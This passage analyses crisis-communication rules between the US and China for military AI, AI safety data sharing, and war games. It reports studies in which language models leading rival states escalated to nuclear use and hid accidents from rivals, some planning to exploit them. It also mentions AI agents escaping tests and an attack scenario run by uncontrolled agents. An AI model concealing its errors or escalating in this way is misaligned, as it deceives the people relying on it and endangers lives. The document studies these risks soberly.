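An uncrewed boat may collide with a destroyer within seconds of a fault, before anyone can send a notice. Rules for military AI therefore have to set out in advance how each side should behave. Godek and Elmgren would leave accidents in the physical world to existing military channels. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested more specific measures in 2021, including an incidents agreement for autonomous vehicles, markings, areas that such vehicles would avoid, and strict human control over nuclear launches. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) developed similar ideas for the western Pacific.

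The Incidents at Sea rules relied on captains who could read a signal and did not want to lose their crews. An uncrewed boat may not respond to a signal, and its commanders may take more risks because no crew is at risk. If it swerves towards a destroyer, the destroyer's captain cannot tell whether a commander ordered the manoeuvre, a remote operator made a mistake or the software failed.

CNAS proposes standard signals, agreed radio frequencies and a way to show that an operator has lost control. It also proposes that both sides avoid blinding the sensors that uncrewed vehicles use to navigate. Suppose a Chinese uncrewed boat heads for an American destroyer at night. Its lights identify it as uncrewed, and the destroyer calls the operator on the agreed frequency. If the boat is signalling a loss of control, the captain has a reason to steer away instead of opening fire.

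A navy could abuse the signal by sending it during deliberate harassment. The captain might not be able to tell a real loss of control from a false claim at the time, but records would help later. If one side repeatedly reported losing control of its boats near the other's warships and almost nowhere else, its explanations would be hard to believe. Both navies would need to keep recordings and discuss them at regular meetings, as the American and Soviet navies did.

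CNAS recommends concentrating on behaviour that the other side can check. Its own proposals vary in this respect.

| Rule | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed vehicles carry agreed lights and markings | Yes, by looking |
| Vehicles broadcast their true position | Yes, by comparing it with radar |
| Armed vehicles stay out of a given area | Partly, because small vehicles can be hard to detect |
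| A marking shows whether software or a person is in control | No |
| Uncrewed vehicles carry no nuclear weapons | Not readily |

Keep-out zones would reduce the number of encounters, but the two governments would have to agree on where to put them. China would probably want a zone covering waters where it already objects to American surveillance. Washington would see that as accepting Chinese control over international waters. A zone around each navy's aircraft carriers might be easier to agree on because it would move with the ships and would not affect territorial claims.

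CNAS suggests starting with a unilateral American declaration, supported by allies, then making small changes to existing US-China agreements before attempting a fuller one. Either side could suspend most of the measures at any time, which makes them easier to accept but would let a government withdraw just as a crisis began. Rules also cannot stop a deliberate act. For example, CNAS doubts that an agreement would have prevented a Russian aircraft from hitting an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023.

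There is some evidence that such rules can limit violence even when they fail to prevent it. When Chinese and Indian troops clashed at their border in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs, possibly because earlier agreements had restricted weapons there. People still died, and some Indian observers believe both countries now regularly violate those agreements.

In a serious crisis, both powers might want to keep the option of attacking drones. Shooting one down shows resolve without killing a crew, so it can be a step between a warning and an attack on a crewed aircraft. Strict protection for drones would remove that step. But shooting down a drone is only safe if the other side also regards the loss as minor, and it might not if the drone had been watching for incoming missiles.

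*Trust by Design?* (2025) goes further than earlier work on what governments should do after an accident. It calls for notification procedures for military AI incidents and joint ways to check compliance, particularly between the United States and China. The military crisis memorandum that the two governments promised in September could include such procedures. They have not announced any agreement specifically on uncrewed ships or aircraft.

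### Human control of nuclear weapons

CNAS would also ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed vehicles, the one measure that neither side could suspend. If an uncrewed submarine lost contact with its headquarters, software would be in control, with no officers aboard who could decide not to fire. Yet the ban is among the hardest rules to verify, because a rival would have to look inside the vehicle, and the US military has a long-standing policy of not discussing whether a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons.

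The Lima statement of 2024 is just as hard to verify. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this matters less than it would in an ordinary arms agreement, because each leader thought human control was good for his own country regardless of what the other did. A government that keeps a rule for its own safety has less reason to cheat, though it could still change its mind if it feared that an enemy strike would destroy its leadership.

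A more useful rule would specify what the human must be able to do. It could require two different kinds of sensor, at least one of which works without AI, to confirm a warning before it reaches the president, and it could give the president access to an officer who had examined the original data. Governments would find it harder to agree on these details than on the principle. According to a summary of a 2026 discussion published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), governments can broadly agree on a text and still disagree about what it requires.

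## What AI safety data can rival powers share?

Washington and Beijing could also exchange information about AI risks when neither has an emergency to report. They could share some of it with almost no disadvantage to themselves, but other information would help the rival build the dangerous system that both governments fear.

### From threat reports to model weights

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four ways cooperation on AI safety could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology such as a power grid, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw in shared software. Given these risks, six kinds of data rank roughly in this order, from easiest to hardest to share.

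| Data | What the giver gains | How it could help the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Threat reports on criminals and terrorists | The rival can stop groups that threaten both | May reveal how the giver found them |
| Incident statistics | Warning of common faults, if the rival reports too | Little, unless the numbers identify a developer |
| Safeguards against misuse | The rival's models become harder to misuse against the giver | May show how to get round the giver's own safeguards |
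| Evaluation methods | Results that both sides can compare | Some methods also improve a model's performance |
| Test results | A rival that takes the danger seriously | Reveals what the giver's models can do |
| Model details | Almost nothing | Lets the rival copy the model |

Threat reports are the first data to share because the country that gives them benefits even if it gets nothing back. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, wants the United States and China to share information on threats to hospitals and power grids. A report could list the web addresses and malicious software that a gang uses without revealing the informant who supplied them. The governments would still disagree about who counts as a criminal, so ordinary fraud is an easier place to start. For example, Beijing might ask for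 help against a dissident, and Washington might suspect that a Chinese gang works for the state.

Incident statistics need a shared definition of an incident. When one of Anthropic's models published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, one country might have counted one incident while another counted 15. Even with the same definition, the more careful country can look worse, because a country that detects eight of its 10 incidents reports more than one that detects two of its 20.

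Sharing safeguards has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from fewer accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing much about the weapons. The United States has a similar interest in Chinese AI safeguards, because anyone can download a Chinese model and use it against an American target. But people can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, which would limit the benefit of sharing them.

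Even friendly governments hold some data back. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American AI institutes should share some kinds of information with their partners, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

### Why a test can show how to build the danger

A test for a dangerous ability consists of tasks, a scoring method and techniques for getting the model to do its best. All three are useful to someone who wants a model with that ability. For example, in a test of whether a model can break into a power company, the tasks describe realistic weaknesses and the answer key explains how to exploit them.

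The scoring program helps a developer even without the answers. A developer with 100 versions of a model can use automatic scores to quickly find the one that is best at breaking in, then train the model by rewarding it whenever its score rises. Developers can just as easily reuse techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

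Evaluators can avoid much of this by sharing how they design a test while keeping the tasks secret. The Canadian AI safety institute recommends such "selective disclosure" for tests involving weapons or hacking, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Secrecy also keeps the test valid, because a model trained on the questions may have memorized the answers. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure environments that keep test data private. A government could use such an environment to test a rival's model without handing over its questions, though both sides would have to trust the software.

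They consider two other areas easier for rivals to cooperate on. One is common procedures, including a definition of an AI incident, since these mostly record what both sides already know. The other is research on verification, or how to check a claim without learning much else. For example, an inspector might confirm how much computing power a training run used without seeing the model. The Open Skies Treaty applied this principle by allowing observation flights over other countries only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

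A test result can be worth sharing even when the test itself is too dangerous to share. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown software flaws. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point that revived US-China talks on AI risk. It showed both governments what such models could do without giving Beijing the model. Anthropic later refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

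### Why each side might stay silent

Suppose a country gains 5 points from receiving a report on AI failures, and the sender loses 3 points through embarrassment and reduced advantage.

|  | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B gets −3 | Both get 0 |

Both countries do better if both report than if neither does. But whatever B does, A is 3 points better off staying silent, and the same is true for B. So in a single exchange, both stay silent.

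Repeated exchanges can change this if each country reports only as long as the other does. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another exchange, the two can expect ten in all, and honest reporting is worth 20 points to each. A country that stays silent gets 5 points once and then nothing, because its rival stops reporting. Reporting is the better choice if the chance of another exchange is at least 60 per cent. Routine monthly exchanges are therefore easier to sustain than reports of rare disasters, because a government that expects the next report in ten years has little to lose by hiding this one.

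Reciprocity works only if each side can find out when the other has hidden an incident. A country that hides every incident and is never caught collects 5 points ten times, or 50 in total. If its rival has a one in six chance of discovering each hidden incident, and stops reporting when it does, hiding incidents is worth 20 points, the same as honesty. With a higher chance of discovery, honesty is the better choice. Outside detection can also make reciprocity unnecessary. If a government loses 6 points when it is caught hiding a failure and 3 when it admits one, it should admit the failure immediately if it thinks discovery is more likely than not.

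The problem also disappears if the sender benefits directly. If A gains 4 points when B acts on its threat report, A nets 1 point by sending it, whatever B does in return. This supports MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal for "parallel" exchanges, in which each government shares its own methods without requiring a concession in return.

### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

The Soviet Union did not publicly admit the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, hours after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force by October, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined it within a few years.

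The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country that has an accident to notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then data that help others predict where the radioactivity will go. The duty applies only if the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify.

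Few accidents since then have been serious enough to test the convention. Japan reported the Fukushima disaster of 2011 to the agency, but South Korea complained that it had no advance warning when the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea that April. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and no other country has admitted to the release. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government could have argued that the convention did not require a report. An AI agreement with a high threshold for reporting would allow the same argument.

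A large radioactive release sets off instruments abroad within days, which gives the convention an advantage that an AI agreement would lack. An AI agent can enter a foreign network without the victim noticing, as the 2026 break-ins showed. Better monitoring by potential victims would therefore encourage honest reports more than stricter wording would.

### The health regulations of 2005

China's first known cases of SARS appeared in November 2002, but it did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, was partly a response to that delay. Under the revised rules, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event might become an international emergency.

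A government must notify the WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it might lead to limits on travel or trade. The regulations also let the WHO use news reports and other unofficial sources, so a government that stays silent risks exposure. If the WHO asks the government to confirm such a report, the government must start doing so within 24 hours.

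Reporting has become faster, but the regulations may not be the reason. In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), Emily Chan and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2009, the timeliness of outbreak discovery improved by about 7 per cent a year and that of public communication by about 6 per cent. Most of that period came before the regulations took effect, and the internet was also spreading. Bochner and colleagues (2023) examined 41 health threats in five countries. National authorities learned of 71 per cent within a day of detection, but local staff had detected only 54 per cent within a week of the threat starting. Detecting outbreaks was a larger problem than reporting them, as has been the case with AI incidents.

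Covid-19 showed the limits of the 24-hour rule. The WHO learned of the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the city health commission's website and an online disease bulletin. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, a day late. An Associated Press investigation found that China held back the virus's genome for more than a week after government laboratories decoded it. A country can meet a deadline with a brief notice that omits the data other countries need most.

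Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron coronavirus variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days other governments were banning flights from the region. A country that reports an AI failure could similarly lose foreign customers for its models. To encourage candid reports, the two powers could agree not to use them as grounds for new trade restrictions, though neither could easily prove why the other had imposed a later restriction.

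### Who shares AI safety data now

Governments and companies have set up several exchanges, but the more detailed ones tend to leave out one of the two powers.

| Arrangement | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Evaluation methods | Member | Not a member |
| OECD incident reporting framework | A common format for reports | OECD member | Not a member |
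| Frontier Model Forum | Threats and weaknesses, shared between companies | American companies | No Chinese companies when sharing began |
| Paris Call | Promises on test findings and incident alerts | Not a signatory, though American companies are | Not a signatory |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Practical cooperation and training | Not a member | Founder |
| APEC | General statements on AI | Member | Member |

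The network of AI institutes has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. It dropped "safety" from its name after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI, the American member, hosted that meeting and says it will use the network to advocate for US interests (NIST, 2026). In July the network completed its first good-practice guide. It is public, so Chinese evaluators can use it, but they had no vote on its contents and have no duty to share their own methods.

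The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025. Its incident database draws on news articles, so it misses incidents that companies keep quiet. In the G7's separate framework, the Hiroshima process, AI developers describe how they manage risk. The G7 updated it in May 2026 and discussed incident sharing at its summit, but the leaders' texts did not mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, were all American when they agreed in 2025 to share information on threats and weaknesses in their models.

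The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is broader but vaguer. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They promise less on incidents, where they see value in sharing timely information about serious cases and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

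The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and remains open to others. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, and if they publish their findings as promised, China will be able to read them without sharing anything in return.

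China is building its own AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders. The organisation had 38 members by August, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). In November a Chinese spokesperson said that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, Xinhua's Chinese service reported. He did not mention exchanging incident reports or test results.

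Chinese authorities are also developing a safety test that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). These would be good subjects for a first exchange, because sharing a test for false answers does not help anyone build a weapon. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchange on incident reports and evaluation methods, but says that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China might therefore refuse to adopt the existing network's guide but could accept a jointly written one.

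Members share much less in forums that include both powers. APEC, a group of Pacific economies, adopted a statement on AI in July. In November a Chinese official said APEC members had reached a consensus but gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*). In 2024 both countries contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, which relied on published research. The most productive exchange may be between academics. Bucknall and colleagues found that researchers in China have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American work on AI safety since 2017.

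### Better safety or less escalation?

No study appears to have measured whether rivals that share safety data escalate their disputes less often. Experience in the nuclear and health fields suggests that sharing can improve safety by helping other countries protect themselves. Comparing members of today's AI arrangements with outsiders would not show whether sharing reduces escalation, because governments mostly share data with countries they already trust.

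Shared data could plausibly prevent military escalation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If Beijing already knew that American AI agents escaped their tests several times a year, it would have more reason to consider whether an apparent attack was an accident. But the same figures would also make a false claim of an accident more believable.

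Withholding data can sour relations between countries. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and the next month China imposed duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said Australia was selling the grain too cheaply, but many Australians saw the duties as punishment. The dispute might not have escalated if China had disclosed more, though Australia might have wanted an inquiry anyway. Russia's silence about the ruthenium cloud caused no comparable dispute, probably because nobody outside Russia was hurt.

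## What do experiments and war games show about communication and AI in a crisis?

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who may communicate, which avoids the selection effects that distort comparisons between real governments. Players in laboratory games cooperate more when they can talk, but most are students playing for small sums. War games put experienced officials in more realistic crises, and some researchers now use language models to play the leaders. None of this work seems to have tested whether a hotline prevents escalation.

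### Games in which players may talk

Many of the laboratory games are prisoner's dilemmas, like the earlier example of two countries tempted to hide their AI failures. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of these experiments and found that pure self-interest usually predicted players' behavior poorly. Letting players talk made them significantly more cooperative, even though it did not change the payoffs.

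*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of this effect and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who could talk was more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which would make the average player who could write more cooperative than about 68 per cent of those who could not communicate. Communication also helped less in small groups than in large ones. An AI incident channel would carry written notices between two governments, so it resembles the settings in which communication helped least.

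Governments also have much better reasons to deceive each other than students in a laboratory do. The students know the payoffs and lose a few dollars if a partner breaks a promise. A government may not know what its rival wants or can do, and a false reassurance could give an attacker a decisive head start. Experimenters also provide a working channel that both players are willing to use, whereas Beijing has refused American calls.

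Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested how people respond to a sender who may have a motive to mislead them. A third party with private information sent a public message to two players in a conflict. Hawkish messages made the players more likely to act aggressively and dovish ones made them less likely to, largely regardless of what the sender stood to gain. On Fearon's reasoning, the players should have discounted some of these messages. If officials were equally trusting, even a false incident notice would calm them, but intelligence services are more suspicious because that is their job.

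### The missing hotline experiment

Founders Pledge, the donor advisory group that categorized the 1967 hotline messages, knew of no experiment on hotlines when it wrote its review. There still seems to be no published war game or survey experiment that varies whether a hotline exists, whether players trust it or whether it fails.

The closest test of this question is probably a set of 2023 war games, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, that varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led Green State, whose treaty ally had a maritime dispute with the nuclear-armed Purple State. CSIS randomly split them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. Over three rounds, Purple moved from a stand-off to limited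 missile strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they first responded or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. But after the widespread attacks, the players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose a harsher conventional response. This fits the idea that sharing some test results could prevent military escalation, but the evidence is weak. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, so a single significant difference could be due to chance. The players also discussed their choices in groups, so the 29 sets of answers were not independent.

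Both groups wanted to talk to Purple, and the group that knew less about its AI put more effort into diplomacy. But CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so no message could have changed them.

### Speed and blame

In the war game behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their machines had to signal resolve, which could leave people less time to correct a mistake. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The study was exploratory and based on one game, so it cannot show how often such escalation would happen, but it supports the case for setting rules for military AI in advance.

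When an AI incident unfolds over days, there is time to communicate, and the main difficulty is knowing whom to blame. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND exercise on this problem, which they ran four times starting in spring 2025. Groups of 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack through cars, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

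Before they knew this, the players' plans depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action.

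A believable message from Beijing in the first hours could therefore have moved the players from one plan to the other. But nobody played China, and the exercise did not compare groups with and without a channel. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The results come from notes on their discussions, which record what Americans thought they would want in a crisis. What they would actually do may differ.

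An agreed definition of an incident might also save time. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants without clear triggers for declaring a national crisis spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise with a similarly ambiguous scenario, in which an AI company may have lost control of a system but there are also signs of foreign interference.

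Two recent war games put AI into a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. At Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, congressional staff and China specialists played Chinese military leaders in a scenario that involved an AI-enabled defensive system. A reporter who took part wrote in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the players came to the brink of all-out war. On 22 July 2026, US lawmakers played a CSIS game in which Chinese hackers used AI to attack ports, railways and airports, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game* (2026). The lawmakers discussed which networks to defend first and how to work with the companies that run them. Neither account compares players who could communicate with the other side to players who could not.

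### Language models as national leaders

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models lead invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. Developers have since released much more capable models.

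Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Only 27 per cent of their conditional threats led the rival to de-escalate on the next turn.

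Payne's games also included accidents, which makes them especially relevant to an incident channel. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced by a more extreme action, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation prompted the responsible side to consider telling its rival, but no model ever told its rival about an accident. Some models instead planned to benefit from looking reckless. Their rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

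The models' silence may have been a reasonable response to the rules. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that admitted an accident had no way to prove it. The result might change if honest notices brought some benefit or if the rival could check them.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also suspect the rules matter. Their game involved two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also described moves in their own words, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so either the goals or the format could explain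 the different results. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times to separate the two explanations.

Jensen and colleagues collected far more data but used a simpler task. They gave eight American and Chinese models single questions about nuclear policy, asked each version of a question five times, and collected 380,560 answers. In the crisis questions, nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers. The combined share for nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

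These rates are far below Payne's 95 per cent, partly because the two studies count differently. Payne counts games, which lasted about 16 turns and included some 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rewards for escalation, the accidents and the deadlines in some of Payne's scenarios might explain much of the remaining gap. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

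### When officials ask a model for advice

These simulations matter for crisis rules mainly because officials may ask a language model what an incident means or how to answer a notice. They don't show how a president or a Chinese leader would behave. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Two duty officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice. An office that uses a model should ask it each question several times and show the decision-maker how much the answers vary.

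Judging by the accidents in Payne's study, a model that helps an official handle an incident might never suggest admitting a mistake. The procedures should therefore require the official to consider sending a notice, whatever the model recommends. Governments could also test in advance whether their models recognise a genuine report of an accident.

We can learn much less from the simulations about whether a channel would work. Jensen and colleagues had the models choose from a fixed list that did not include private messages to the rival, and such a list can keep models from giving more conciliatory answers. When they let the models reject the listed answers to some arms control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

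### How to test an incident channel

A better experiment would put live teams on both sides, so that a message could change what the rival does. Each team could have a political leader, a military adviser and an AI specialist. During a dispute over Taiwan, an AI agent from one country enters a power company in the other. In half the games this is an accident, and in the other half the team from the agent's country has ordered the attack and earns points if the victim believes it was an accident. Only that team knows which is true. The organisers assign each game at random to one of five conditions.

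| Condition | How the teams can communicate |
|---|---|
| No channel | Public statements, and diplomatic messages that take a day to arrive |
| Working channel | Written notices and questions that arrive within an hour |
| Channel with evidence | The same, but the sender can list the accounts the agent used and the victim can check them |
| Distrusted channel | A working channel, but the briefing describes an earlier notice that proved false |
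| Failed channel | The teams expect a working channel, but nothing gets through for the first 24 hours |

The main outcome would be whether either side used military force. Judges who did not know which condition each game tested would also rate the most severe economic, diplomatic and military steps. The theoretical paper *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) predicts that private reassurance makes conflicts less likely to start but does not shorten them. The organisers should therefore record when fighting starts and how long it lasts. They should also record how many accidents the responsible teams report, and how quickly.

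Every few hours of game time, the victim team would privately estimate the chance that the intrusion was deliberate. These estimates would show how often a channel stops a team from mistaking an accident for an attack, and how often it leads a team to accept a real attack as an accident. A channel that reduced the first error might still be harmful if it greatly increased the second. Comparing games where the channel fails with games that have no channel would show whether unexpected silence makes a crisis worse.

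If the channel had the same effect as written messages in Balliet's review, the experiment would need about 75 games in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With six people in each game, the five conditions would require 2,250 people, compared with the 29 in CSIS's games.

Researchers could start more cheaply by using language models to find loopholes in the rules. They could then survey several hundred military officers, who would read about the same intrusion, with or without a notice, and choose a response. That would test how people react to a notice but not whether a government would send one, so researchers would still need some live games. Former Chinese officials should play the Chinese side in at least some of them, because Americans in that role, as in the Hoover game, may act the way Americans expect Beijing to act.
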